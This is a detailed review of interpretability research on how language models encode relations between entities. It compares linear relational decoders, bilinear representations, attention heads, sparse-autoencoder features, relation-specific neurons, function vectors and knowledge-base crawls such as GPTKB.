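In the "identity" group, a decoder only has to copy part of the subject, such as "Fermat" from "Fermat's Last Theorem". The gender group split into roles (occupations, degrees and traits) and named people (such as athletes, authors and actors). The decoders revealed no property common to the age relations. Where two relations shared no property, the scores were zero. The other two models showed the same kind of block structure.

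Christ and colleagues conclude that decoders mainly extract properties. On this account, the decoder for *city in country* extracts a broad property, "country of X", rather than the relation between cities and countries. The vectors of cities, foods, landmarks and languages all encode this property in a similar form.

### What holds a block together

The country block fits this account well. Landmarks are in different countries, so a decoder built from cities can't score highly on them by always giving the same answer. The decoders for the inside and outside colours of fruit also fit. Each scored only about 0.3 on its own relation but did about as well on the other, although many fruits are a different colour inside. However, each relation has about thirty examples, so a score of 0.3 is only around ten right answers.

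The mistakes models make indirectly support the view that decoders capture broader properties. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* examined four models' wrong answers about real people, companies and places. For more linear relations, the wrong answers were more often of the right type, such as a real country that happened to be the wrong one (correlations of 0.75 to 0.82). For less linear relations, the models more often invented a name. This pattern would fit a linear step that identifies only the type of answer, such as a country, with other information needed to pick the right one. But the answers came from the models, not from decoders, and nobody has shown that such a step caused them.

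The two antonym decoders are better described as capturing one broad relation, *opposite*, which the dataset divides by part of speech, than as capturing a property. The opposites of adjectives and nouns don't come from a shared set of answers, and "cold" isn't a property of "hot" in the way that Japan is a property of sushi. The decoders for cities and landmarks could also be capturing a relation broader than the dataset's entries. Part of the disagreement between "relation" and "property" is therefore about how finely to divide relations, and cross-evaluation can't settle that.

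Decoders in the identity block mostly need to reproduce the start of the subject, which earns full credit because the test checks only the first token. This block involves neither a property nor a broader relation.

The age group failed even though its relations share a topic, so a common topic evidently isn't enough to make decoders interchangeable. The answers in that group are of different kinds: animals, numbers and words like "young". But a common set of answers isn't enough either, because decoders weren't interchangeable between the two gender blocks, which both have "man" and "woman" as answers.

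### Chosen relations and easy answers

Christ and colleagues chose the new relations to overlap, so the number of blocks can't show how common overlap is. In the original 47, which nobody had selected for overlap, the decoders were mostly not interchangeable. The extended dataset therefore shows that decoders for different relations can be interchangeable, but not that they usually are. This objection does not appear in the published criticism, but it weakens the word "mainly" in their conclusion.

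Small answer sets cause another problem. The decoders for the genders of occupations, degrees and traits scored about 0.65 on one another's subjects, and the occupation decoder beat the trait decoder on traits. But with two possible answers, always giving the more common one scores at least 50%. On the 19 occupations, this guess gets at least 10 right, while a score of 0.65 means about 12. That is weak evidence that a decoder has extracted anything from the subject, and the occupation decoder's higher score on traits could easily be chance.

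Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of decoders in general in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, which tests 28 of the 47 relations in a newer model, OLMo 3 7B. They point out that a decoder can be faithful by elimination when there are few possible answers. Merullo and colleagues preferred to measure causality because faithfulness can also be high when a model predicts the same token very often. Christ and colleagues measured only faithfulness. A stronger test of whether two decoders are interchangeable would check whether edits made with one also work for the other's relation.

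Comparing each score with a majority guess, which always gives the relation's most common object, would also help. Christ and colleagues did this for the compressed decoders described below, which they tested on subjects left out of training. Across the extended dataset, the decoders averaged 0.42 and the guess 0.30. The decoders beat the guess on 49 relations, tied on 8 and did worse on the remaining 22. Christ and colleagues give no such baseline for the cross-evaluation, so readers can't tell which blocks would beat it. Valer and colleagues also offer a score that approaches 1 when a model gives nearly the same probabilities whatever the subject is. Applying it to the decoders' outputs would show which blocks rest on default answers.

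Checking only the first token reduces the number of distinct answers. Rohweder and colleagues found that in six of the 47 relations, more than 25% of the objects share their first token with another object. The figure was 61% for mothers, 58% for fathers and 45% for universities, many of which begin with "University". Their model answered "University" for 54 of the 91 people in that relation, so a decoder could match it more than half the time without distinguishing one university from another. Countries and antonyms are less affected, although the United States and the United Kingdom may well share a first token too.

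### Capitals and largest cities

A sharper test of the property account needs two relations with the same subjects and the same kind of object but different answers. Rohweder and colleagues used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. If decoders extract only "some city of this country", the decoder for capitals should predict capitals no better than the decoder for largest cities does.

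They combined the offset from one relation's decoder with the subject-dependent matrix term from the other's. They did the same with two relations for athletes, the sport they play and their position in it. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Offset from | Subjects | With its own matrix term | With the other relation's matrix term | Offset alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| country to capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
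| country to largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| athlete to position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| athlete to sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

The offset for capitals still produced 12 capitals when combined with the matrix term for largest cities. The matrix terms are therefore largely interchangeable, as the property account predicts. But the offset determines whether the output is a capital or a largest city, even though it produces no correct city alone. The result did not depend on the choice of examples. Averaged over 500 offsets built from other subjects, using the wrong matrix term reduced the number of correct answers by only one or two.

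Complete decoders therefore contain something specific to the relation. A single formula could score at most 22 across the two city tests, because each country's correct answer differs between them, but the two decoders scored 24 in total. That margin is narrow and comes from one model and 22 countries, so the swapped offsets are the better evidence. Cross-evaluation can't show what each part of a decoder contributes, because it moves both parts together.

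Rohweder and colleagues also could predict which relations have faithful decoders without using the relation itself. They applied a version of the Jacobian method to the neutral prompt "... is known for" and measured how highly the result ranked the model's answer to the relation's question. Across the 28 relations, this ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.69. Relations seem to decode well when the subject alone makes the model likely to produce the object. When the model wrote freely about cities, it mentioned the right country 96% of the time, but when it wrote about people, it named their fathers only 11% of the time. This supports Christ and colleagues' view of where the information comes from, but it is a correlation and doesn't show that decoders rely on the same part of the vector.

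The model's attention heads show a similar mixture of shared and specific parts. Heads are the units that make up the attention step in each layer, and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 of them in total. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) studied prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", where the first sentence makes the wrong answer, Tokyo, more likely. For each of 19 relations, they searched for 80 heads whose removal reduces this effect, then tested each set of heads on the other relations.

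They scored each set by how much of the damage it repaired, relative to the average set. A set scored 0.51 above average on the relation it came from, 0.07 above on relations of the same family (such as part and whole) and 0.05 below on the rest. But one set found from a mixture of all the relations repaired slightly more damage than the specialised sets did on their own relations. These heads copy words from the prompt and may have no role in recalling facts, so the result is only an analogy for fact recall.

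### Compressing the decoders

A matrix for GPT-J has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so 47 of them contain

$$47 \times 4096^2 = 788{,}529{,}152$$

numbers. Christ and colleagues replaced them all with a tensor network, which here means a few small arrays of numbers that multiply together to produce any of the 47 matrices on demand. Networks with fewer than a million numbers were more faithful than the 788 million, which averaged 0.41.

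The simpler of their two designs works as follows. One matrix shrinks the subject's vector from 4,096 numbers to, say, 100, and another expands 100 numbers back to 4,096 for the object. Between them sits the core, a stack of small matrices that all relations share. The network also takes a vector that represents the relation and reduces it to a short list of weights, which determine how to mix the small matrices. With eight in the stack, the decoder matrix for relation $R$ is

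$$W_R = P_o \left( \sum_{k=1}^{8} c_k K_k \right) P_s^{\top}$$

where $P_s$ shrinks the subject's vector, $P_o$ expands the result, $K_1$ to $K_8$ are the shared matrices and $c_1$ to $c_8$ are the weights for $R$. The design is called order-3 because each number in the core has three indices, for subject, relation and object. A small addition supplies the offset. One of the sizes that Christ and colleagues tried has these dimensions, and its number of parameters is

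$$4096 \times (100 + 8 + 100) + 100 \times 8 \times 100 = 931{,}968$$

or about 1/850 of the original.

The comparison with the 788 million numbers favours the network, because Jacobian decoders are meant to reproduce GPT-J's answers, including its mistakes, while the network was trained on the true answers until it stopped improving. GPT-J gets about half of the facts in the list wrong. A decoder that reproduced it perfectly would get these wrong too, while a trained network could learn some of them from the dataset. Performance on new subjects is a better test, and there the network matched or beat a majority guess on only 34 of the 47 relations. The network did depend on information from the language model, however. When Christ and colleagues replaced the subject and object vectors with random ones, small networks couldn't even memorise the training facts.

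They also trained a separate, simplified matrix for each relation on the same true answers, which is a fairer comparison. The shared network still did better at a similar size. Sharing has a built-in advantage. The simplest way to compress a matrix is to limit its rank, the number of independent directions it can use. Separate rank-2 matrices for the 47 relations already take 770,048 numbers. In the shared network, each relation can use up to 100 directions because all the relations use the same $P_s$ and $P_o$.

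The 47 relations compress well even though they overlap little in the cross-evaluation. Christ and colleagues take this to mean that the network uses patterns beyond the similarity of particular relations. So the compression doesn't confirm that many decoders extract the same properties, or show that there are fewer relations than the list suggests.

### Relations left out of training

The network takes a vector for the relation as input, so it can produce a decoder for a relation that was not in its training data. If this worked in general, a modest sample of relations might be enough to complete a map.

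Christ and colleagues held out 20 relations from the extended dataset. The network's decoders for these beat a majority guess on 15, and on 12 they beat Jacobian decoders built from the relation's own examples. The network succeeded on relations so close to one in the training set that the two relations' decoders were interchangeable. The dataset was designed to contain many such similar relations. If *year of death* is held out, for example, several other relations with years as answers are almost certain to be in the training set. The network had learned to recognise which group a new relation belonged to, and failed on relations outside the groups it was trained on. Adding a component to reorganise the relation vectors did not substantially improve the results.

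The 50 arithmetic relations, half of them additions and half subtractions, gave a very different result. Each has about 100 to 200 examples, and Christ and colleagues again held out a quarter of the relations. Over three runs, the network averaged 0.992 on the relations it had trained on and 0.96 on held-out relations such as adding 6.

This success doesn't fit the idea that linear formulas extract only broad properties. All 50 relations have numbers as both subjects and objects, so a formula that captured only "some number" would be useless. To score 0.96, the network has to turn 13 into 19 for one relation and into 10 for another. When the relation vectors were random instead of meaningful, the network still memorised the training examples, but its performance on held-out pairs collapsed.

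The difference most likely arises because the arithmetic relations are arranged in a line. *Number plus 6* lies between *number plus 5* and *number plus 7*, and the random split leaves most held-out relations with close neighbours on both sides. No similar line is known to connect *plays the instrument* to *company CEO*. Christ and colleagues suggest that wider generalisation would require a denser sample of relations and a linear arrangement of their decoders, which they consider strong assumptions.

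A sample can therefore fill in a family of relations whose members differ in one known respect, but those are the least needed entries on a map. Outside such families, a sample can help place a new relation next to one already on the map, which is useful for merging duplicates. Like the probing datasets, it can't reveal relations that nobody has thought of.

### Structure that decoders miss

All these decoders take a subject and return an object. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, tested a formula that takes both and scores whether they belong together:

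$$f_r(\mathbf{s}, \mathbf{o}) = \mathbf{s}^{\top} M_r \, \mathbf{o}$$

The matrix $M_r$ represents the relation, and the score should be close to 1 for true pairs and 0 for false ones. The formula is called bilinear because it is linear in each of the two vectors. Unlike a decoder, it can accept several objects for one subject. It also gives the reverse relation for free, because

$$\mathbf{s}^{\top} M_r \, \mathbf{o} = \mathbf{o}^{\top} M_r^{\top} \mathbf{s}$$

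where $M_r^{\top}$ is the same matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. Suppose that Ann's vector is $(1, 0)$, Bob's is $(0, 1)$, and the matrix for *husband* has a 1 in its upper right corner and zeros elsewhere. The score for Bob as Ann's husband is 1, and the score for Ann as Bob's husband is 0. Exchanging rows and columns reverses the two scores, which makes it the matrix for *wife*.

To test whether language models can develop this structure, Kim and colleagues trained 27 small transformers on statements about 1,000 invented families of ten people, using eight relations such as *husband* and *sister*. For half of the families, they left out every statement about fathers and mothers, though a model could still infer these facts from the statements about sons, daughters and spouses. All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly, but only some could infer the missing ones. Those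 models were all trained with strong weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small, but some models trained this way still failed, depending on their random starting point.

In a model that succeeded, the bilinear formula identified the right relative more than 95% of the time in the middle layers, while Jacobian decoders stayed around or below one third. Each family has three candidates for each relation, so a decoder that extracted only broad properties, such as the family and the kind of relative, and ignored the subject would score one third. The model did contain the specific relation, but in a form that the Jacobian decoders could not express. Christ and colleagues' conclusion may therefore hold for linear decoders but not for the models they come from.

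The matrices also combined in the same way as the relations. Exchanging the rows and columns of the matrix for *husband* gave a working matrix for *wife*, and multiplying the matrices for *husband* and *mother* gave one for *father*. With the combinations that Kim and colleagues tested, four of the eight relations (*husband*, *mother*, *son* and *sister*) would be enough to derive the other four. A map that recorded such matrices could be much shorter than a list of relations. When the researchers edited models to change a woman's husband, models with a strong bilinear structure also updated the father of her children, while models without it mostly did not.

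So far this shows only that the structure can arise. The families were artificial and perfectly regular, and a model that failed to infer the missing facts showed no clear structure. Kim and colleagues have not looked for the structure in large models trained on ordinary text, and they doubt that such models store all knowledge in a single form.

A failure to answer a reversed question does not prove that the structure is missing, either. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, also trained models from scratch on invented people. With 10,000 training samples written in ten layouts, a model could read that one new person was the father of another and complete the reverse statement about the son 95% of the time. But accuracy dropped sharply when a question required the names in the opposite order from the training text. It did not drop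 for a diffusion model, which does not generate text strictly from left to right. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reversal failures come mainly from word order rather than from a failure to learn the inverse relation. A map based on a model's answers could therefore omit a relation's inverse even when the model has learned how the two are connected.

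## Searching from the model's components instead of from a list

Every relation decoder starts from a relation that someone has already thought of. The alternative is to start from the model's components, which can be counted. GPT2-XL, for example, has 1,200 attention heads. A researcher could work out what each head does and record any relations found, including ones that appear in no dataset. Researchers have tried versions of this with attention heads, neurons, and features that a second network extracts from hidden representations, but in each case they have still used a list of relations at some point.

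### Reading a head from its weights

An attention head does two jobs. It selects which earlier tokens to draw on, and it turns what it finds there into an update to the current token's vector. MAPS, a method from *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* by Elhelo and Geva (2024), examines only the second job, which depends on a matrix of weights called $W_{VO}$. To find out which words this matrix connects, they calculate

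$$M = E \, W_{VO} \, U$$

where $E$ contains the model's input vector for each token and $U$ converts vectors back into scores for tokens. The result is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row "France" and column "Paris" measures how strongly the head would promote "Paris" after attending to "France". GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion entries per head, and the calculation doesn't require running the model on any text.

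Nobody can inspect a table that large by eye. Elhelo and Geva read it in two ways, and the first starts from a list. They assembled pairs for 20 relations, such as country to capital, verb to past tense and English to Spanish, partly from Wikidata and the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues and partly by asking ChatGPT for examples. A head's score for relation $R$ is the share of pairs in which the object is among the $k$ highest entries in the subject's row:

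$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t) \in D_R} \mathbb{1}\left[t \in \text{top-}k(\mathbf{m}_s)\right]$$

Here $D_R$ is the set of pairs and $\mathbf{m}_s$ is the row for subject $s$. For most relations, $k$ was 10, or 25 for the Llama models, which have a larger vocabulary. A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%, so seven of GPT2-XL's 43 country–capital pairs are enough. Random matrices almost never reach this threshold. In GPT2-XL, 250 of the 1,200 heads implemented at least one relation, compared with five of 1,200 random matrices. In the other five models, the largest of which was Llama 3.1 70B, no random matrix passed.

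Elhelo and Geva tested whether these heads matter by switching off the highest-scoring heads for a relation and asking the model questions that required that relation. They switched off up to 150 heads at a time, about a tenth of the heads in Pythia 12B, the model in this table.

| Relation | Accuracy, intact model | Without the relation's heads | Without random heads | Other relations, before and after |
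|---|---|---|---|---|
| country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89%, 90% |
| adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92%, 63% |
| object to category | 78% | 39% | 68% | 90%, 87% |
| noun to pronoun | 88% | 46% | 86% | 90%, 88% |

The result for capitals is striking because Elhelo and Geva identified the heads from the weights alone. The last column is weaker evidence because they chose comparison relations that shared few heads with the one they were testing, and some of the contrast follows from that choice. The effects were also often smaller in the Llama models.

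Their second way of reading the table needs no list of relations. For each head, they found the 30 tokens whose vectors $W_{VO}$ enlarges most and took the five highest entries in each token's row of the table. They gave these 150 pairs to GPT-4o and asked it to describe any pattern or say that there was none. GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT2-XL and Pythia 6.9B. The share was 60–96% in the middle and upper layers but 20–60% in the earliest and last ones.

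Many of these patterns are not relations in the usual sense. Elhelo and Geva examined 107 of the described heads and classed 38% as semantic. The others, for example, capitalise words or complete a word from its first piece ("inhib" to "inhibition"). If those 107 are typical, about a quarter of all heads have a semantic pattern that GPT-4o could describe. One of these heads links day to month, month to year and year to decade, which none of the 20 predefined relations covers. So the method can find relations its designers did not list, although this one is easy to name once you see it.

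Less familiar regularities are harder to find this way, because GPT-4o has to describe them. A head with a pattern that no one has put into words would probably end up among the 38% with no description, together with heads that have no pattern. People also checked some of GPT-4o's answers about whether a pattern was present, and only 80% were correct. The 30 tokens GPT-4o was given for each head are a tiny sample of the vocabulary, so a head could do something different for other words.

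### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to reconstruct each hidden representation by combining a few features from a large dictionary. Limiting how many features can be active at once often produces features that people can recognise, such as a topic or a grammatical role.

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) used existing autoencoders to study four relations from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings. They drew 1,000 pairs each of synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms (a more general word, such as "animal" for "dog") and hyponyms (a more specific one, such as "beagle"), plus 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put each pair into three neutral sentences, such as "Consider A and B together", and trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the model's representations to tell the five groups apart.

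Guessing would be right about 20% of the time. At its best layer, the probe recognised 98% of antonyms in Llama 3.1 8B and 68% in the much smaller Pythia-70M. Synonyms were hardest, at 74% and 49%. Diera and Scherp also swapped the two words in each pair and changed the label to match. Accuracy fell by 7–9 percentage points for hypernyms and 24–29 for hyponyms, whereas the swap would not have affected a probe that had captured the two relations as the reverse of each other.

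Diera and Scherp then looked for the autoencoder features responsible. For each relation, they ranked all 32,768 features by their weight in a probe and kept the top 256 for Llama and 296 for the smaller models. These counts are weak evidence of how many features a relation needs, because they capped the search at 1% of the dictionary and took the smallest set that had 90% of the effect of that 1%.

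Finally, they added a relation's features to the representations of unrelated words and removed them from the representations of word pairs that have the relation. The table shows the results for Llama.

| Relation | Recognised by the probe (best layer) | Unrelated pairs switched to the relation (net) | True pairs lost after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 98% | 79% | 62% |
| Hyponym | 84% | 75% | 41% |
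| Hypernym | 75% | 69% | 35% |
| Synonym | 74% | 66% | 24% |

Removing features had less effect than adding them. Diera and Scherp take this as a sign that the model's encoding of hypernyms in particular is redundant. In GPT-2, adding features switched at most 9% of pairs.

However, as Diera and Scherp acknowledge, the last two columns measure the probe's output, not the model's text. The probe's score is a weighted sum of the features, so changing the features with the largest weights necessarily changes the score. The experiment therefore shows that a probe can read the relations from a small part of the dictionary, but not that Llama uses those features.

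The autoencoders learned their features without labels, but Diera and Scherp used WordNet's labels to select among them, so the search still depended on a list of relations. One could instead inspect the features first to see what activates them, and *Position* (2025) argues that the strength of sparse autoencoders is discovering unknown concepts. This is harder for relations, because a feature is active or inactive on one vector and so naturally describes one thing, such as being a city. To study a link between two words, Diera and Scherp had to put both words in one sentence and average over the whole sentence.

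It is also doubtful whether the features are the model's own units. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders that perform similarly can contain different features, so two researchers could extract different sets from the same model. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared methods for locating the variables a model uses in a task. Autoencoder features did no better than the raw entries of the hidden vector, and a method trained with labels did best.

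Transcoders may suit relations better than autoencoders. A transcoder learns to reproduce what an MLP does to its input, whereas an autoencoder learns to rebuild a vector. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared the two on a model whose true features were known. The transcoder's features had an average similarity of 0.71 to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.47 for the autoencoder's. A relation appears in the model as an operation on a subject, so it makes sense to look at what components do as well as what vectors contain. Nobody seems to have tried this on a broad set of relations yet.

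### Neurons that respond to one relation

In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether some MLP neurons respond to a relation regardless of its subject. An MLP neuron produces a single number for each token, and by their count Llama 2 7B has 835,584 such neurons. They used the 12 relations with more than 300 facts each in the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues. For each relation, they ranked the neurons by how well their output separated prompts about that relation from prompts about the others, and took the top 3,000 as the relation's neurons.

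They then set those neurons to zero and tested the model on 50 facts with new subjects. Accuracy fell for most relations, while setting 3,000 random neurons to zero made little difference. The subjects were new, so the neurons can't simply have stored the facts used to find them.

A neuron could still pass the test by responding to the topic instead of the relation. For example, only one of the 12 relations is about stars, so a neuron that detects stars would separate that relation's prompts from all the others. Liu and colleagues checked this by finding neurons for types of subject, such as companies and landmarks. The neurons for *company CEO* overlapped noticeably with those for companies, but most neurons belonged to only one of the two kinds. Switching off the relation neurons also lowered accuracy in most cases when the researchers asked the questions in German, Spanish, French, Chinese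 or Japanese, so the neurons don't merely detect English phrasing.

The number of neurons involved varied widely between relations. Removing 50 cut accuracy on stars and their constellations from 80% to 50%, whereas the model still got about 20% of people's occupations right with 50,000 neurons switched off. Even within a relation, the neurons did not divide neatly into groups responsible for different facts. Liu and colleagues found 103 facts that the model could still recall without the top 1,000 neurons but not without the top 3,000. When they switched off only the additional 2,000 neurons, the model lost 25 of these facts. It lost the other 78 only when both groups were switched off.

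The same neurons also served several relations. *Mother* and *father* shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, unsurprisingly, since the two lists contain many of the same people. But switching off the neurons for constellations also lowered accuracy on the continents of landmarks. In the 7B model, accuracy on mothers improved when the researchers switched off the neurons for any of five other relations.

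If every relation needed 3,000 neurons of its own, Llama 2 7B would have room for only 278 relations. The researchers chose the figure of 3,000, so 278 is not a real limit, but such a low number makes it unlikely that a model keeps a separate set of neurons for each relation it knows.

### One vector per relation

A function vector combines the output of several heads. Eric Todd and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. They gave a model prompts with examples of a relation, such as "new : old, short : long, rich :", for which the right continuation is "poor". They also made versions with the pairs shuffled, so that the examples no longer had a relation in common. They then replaced one head's output in the shuffled prompt with its average output from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Typically they kept the ten heads with the largest effect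 and added up their average outputs:

$$\mathbf{v}_R = \sum_{a \in A} \bar{\mathbf{a}}_R$$

where $A$ is the set of selected heads and $\bar{\mathbf{a}}_R$ is a head's average output for relation $R$. Adding $\mathbf{v}_R$ to the hidden representation in a prompt that contains only the word "rich" makes "poor" more likely, with no examples at all.

Kang and colleagues improved these vectors by training them while keeping the model fixed, using as few as ten word pairs for some relations. On six simple relations, GPT-J answered 5% of such one-word prompts correctly on its own, 42% with the original function vectors, and 75% with the trained ones. The test words weren't in the training pairs, and the vector is the same for every word, so it can't contain their individual answers. It seems to specify which relation to apply, and the model supplies the answer. For GPT-J, the vector has 4,096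 numbers, far fewer than a relation decoder needs.

The trained vectors also affected which relations produced similar activity in GPT-J. Kang and colleagues compared the model's internal activity on different word pairs with people's judgements of how alike the relations were. In one of two experiments, the correlation was 0.61 for the model alone, 0.67 with the original vectors and 0.83 with the trained ones. In the other, training the vectors raised the correlation only from 0.78 to 0.79.

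All of this starts from 118 relations that people had already listed, but Kang and colleagues also found a way to represent relations outside the list. Given the pair "nose : scent", they add each of the 118 vectors in turn and measure how likely the model becomes to follow "nose" with "scent". They use these probabilities, after a further trained adjustment, to mix the 118 vectors into a new one, then apply it to "antenna" to find the word that completes the analogy. They tested this on 374 analogy questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test, and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top five. The mixed vectors raised GPT-J's score by 19 percentage points and Llama 3.1's by 6, from 53% to 59%. A map could use such mixtures to place an unnamed relation among named ones. But someone must still supply the pair of words, and the small gain for Llama suggests that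 mixtures of these 118 vectors miss many relations.

Other evidence confirms that models represent the requested relation separately from the subject, at least in some layers. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, took the vector at the end of a prompt about the language of Japan and put it into a prompt about the capital of France. If the vector carries only the relation, the model should answer "French". At the best middle layer, this kind of transfer worked in 79–86% of cases in four models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models gave the answer from the first prompt ("Japanese") at most 11% of the time at that layer, but increasingly often in later layers. The eight kinds of prompt, which included capitals, plurals and opposites, again came from a list.

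A vector for a relation may still depend on how the researcher asks the question. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for seven relations from three kinds of prompt: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. For the same relation, the vectors from open and multiple-choice questions were nearly at right angles, so they had almost nothing in common. The vectors also carried over features of the prompt. When the researchers steered Llama 3.1 70B with the vector for *opposite* on the word "salty", the vector from open English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, while the one from multiple-choice questions mostly made the model produce an opening bracket.

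Opiełka and colleagues then used a second method, selecting heads whose output was similar whenever the relation was the same, whatever the format. Vectors built from these heads promoted "sweet" in all three cases, by 35 to 54 points, though their effects were generally smaller. In each of the four models, the two methods' top 20 heads had at most four in common. Searching for the parts that drive a model's answers can therefore produce a different map from searching for the parts that represent a relation consistently.

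### From parts to a list of relations

Attention heads, like neurons, do not correspond one to one with relations. MAPS found 31 heads in Pythia 12B that link countries to capitals. It also found that between 11% and 38% of the heads it classified, depending on the model, implemented relations from more than one category, such as translation and factual knowledge. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from what heads attend to. Leaving aside the tokens that heads attend to when they have nothing to contribute, less than a quarter of the median head's attention goes to its main operation. A complete list of heads would therefore not give the number of relations, and a label such as "capital head" describes only part of what a head does.

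Some methods need no labels. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the weights of a small model (67 million parameters) into simple pieces without a list of what to look for. About 10,000 pieces were active, and the model used an average of 205 of them at each position in a text. A person or another model would then have to interpret the pieces and decide which ones correspond to relations. GPT-J is about 90 times larger than this model, and the strongest current models are larger still. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) also works without labels, comparing attention heads by how much their weights overlap, but this does not directly identify what the heads do.

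Partial automation is more realistic. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) finds the heads for function vectors by checking which ones depart most from their average behaviour on ordinary text. Researchers then don't have to patch heads one at a time, but they still need prompts that demonstrate the relation. Such shortcuts reduce the work of studying each relation already on a list but don't find new relations to add.

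It is still unclear how much of a model's relational behaviour the known components account for, because the available figures measure other things. The 62% from MAPS is a share of heads, and a head with a description may contribute little to any answer. Agarwal's 79–86% is the success rate of a transplant on selected relations. Popovič and Färber's classifier comes a little closer, because it identifies a sentence's relation from the heads' separate outputs. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it picked the correct relation out of five 91% of the time, compared with 87% when given the attention layer's combined output. With 16 relations, its score fell to 72%. It was most precise on relations whose signal came from only a few heads, so the relations spread across the most heads are the hardest to find this way. These scores also measure only what a probe can extract, and all 16 relations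 came from Wikidata.

A direct measurement would switch off every component that nobody has labelled and count how many questions about relations the model still answers. But those questions would have to cover relations in general, so choosing them would require the kind of list this approach was meant to replace.

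## Drawing out a model's knowledge by recursive questioning

Researchers can take their questions from the model's own answers instead of choosing them. They ask the model for facts about one person, then about the places and organisations it names in its reply, then about whatever it names in those replies. This procedure, called a crawl, uses only the model's text output, so it can map the relations a model states but not those that only a decoder could extract from its representations.

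### Relations first, then objects

In *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*, Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023) introduced LMCRAWL, which they believe was the first crawl to start from a single name, without a list of relations. The program first prompted GPT-3 for the relations that applied to a subject. This prompt showed the format with seven examples from Wikidata, such as the painter René Magritte with *place of birth*, *spouse* and *field of work*. The program then prompted GPT-3 for the objects of each relation in turn. For Alan Turing and *educated at*, the objects were King's College and Sherborne School.

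To reduce wrong answers, the program made three extra requests for alternative wordings of each relation, such as *profession* for *occupation*, and kept an object only if at least two wordings led to it. The prompt also included examples where the right response was "Don't know", based on questions that GPT-3 had got wrong. These precautions raised the share of correct facts about 100 test subjects from 55% to 83% and only slightly reduced the number of facts.

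The crawls were small, however. Cohen and colleagues went at most two steps from each of 140 starting points, and the 20 subjects they used during development averaged about 70 facts each. They gave cost as one reason for not going further. For a subject with ten relations, the program needs one request to list the relations, 30 to reword them, and 40 to find the objects, because each relation now has four wordings. That makes 71 requests before the program tries any alternative names for the subject.

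In a later crawl, *GPTKB* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) questioned a model about 5.8 million subjects, which would have taken over 400 million requests at 71 per subject. It therefore dropped the separate relation stage and asked for complete triples. This misses any relation that the model would list for a subject but can't complete. However, the new prompt also leaves out the Wikidata examples that may have led GPT-3 to use Wikidata's vocabulary.

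### One request per subject

GPTKB is the name of both the method and the knowledge bases it produces. The first version queried GPT-4o-mini, starting with Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who in 1945 proposed linking documents. The starting point, or seed, matters little because general knowledge is densely connected. From Bush, the crawl reached the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three.

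For each subject, the program prompts the model to return all the facts it knows about that subject as triples. At least one triple must use the relation *instanceOf*, which states what kind of thing the subject is. The model can choose any names for the other relations. If it doesn't know the subject, it should return an empty list.

The prompt also suggests how many facts to give: 50 to 100 or more for very popular subjects, and 5 or 10 for less popular ones. Without this guidance, models gave similar numbers of facts for Einstein and for obscure subjects. But the suggested numbers also affected the results. About 651,000 subjects, more than a fifth of the total, got ten triples, so the length of an entry is a poor measure of how much the model knows.

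Next, the program picks out the objects that are named entities, such as people, organisations and works of art, and adds the new ones to the queue of subjects. It works through the queue in layers, finishing all the subjects one step from Bush before moving on to those two steps away. Requests within a layer do not depend on one another, so the program could send up to a million subjects at once.

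The crawl questioned GPT-4o-mini about 5.8 million subjects and received a non-empty answer for 2.9 million. It produced 101 million triples in 27 hours and cost $3,500, including trial runs. The researchers stopped it after ten layers, a limit that Giordano and Razniewski (2025) call artificial in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*. The number of triples therefore does not show how many more the model could have produced.

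### Why only named entities become subjects

In early attempts, the crawl drifted into translations and other knowledge about language. For example, a model might give the Hungarian name of the Danube. The next question could then be about that word, and the answer could contain its translations into ten more languages, each of which would become a new subject. Hu and colleagues solved this by allowing only named entities into the queue.

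Existing software for recognising names did badly at this because it is designed for whole sentences, and the crawl supplies only short labels. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini for this step too. Some labels are ambiguous on their own, even to a language model. For example, 01099 is both a postcode in Dresden and the name of a band. The latest version of GPTKB therefore gives the model the whole triple. It also accepts only English names in Latin script.

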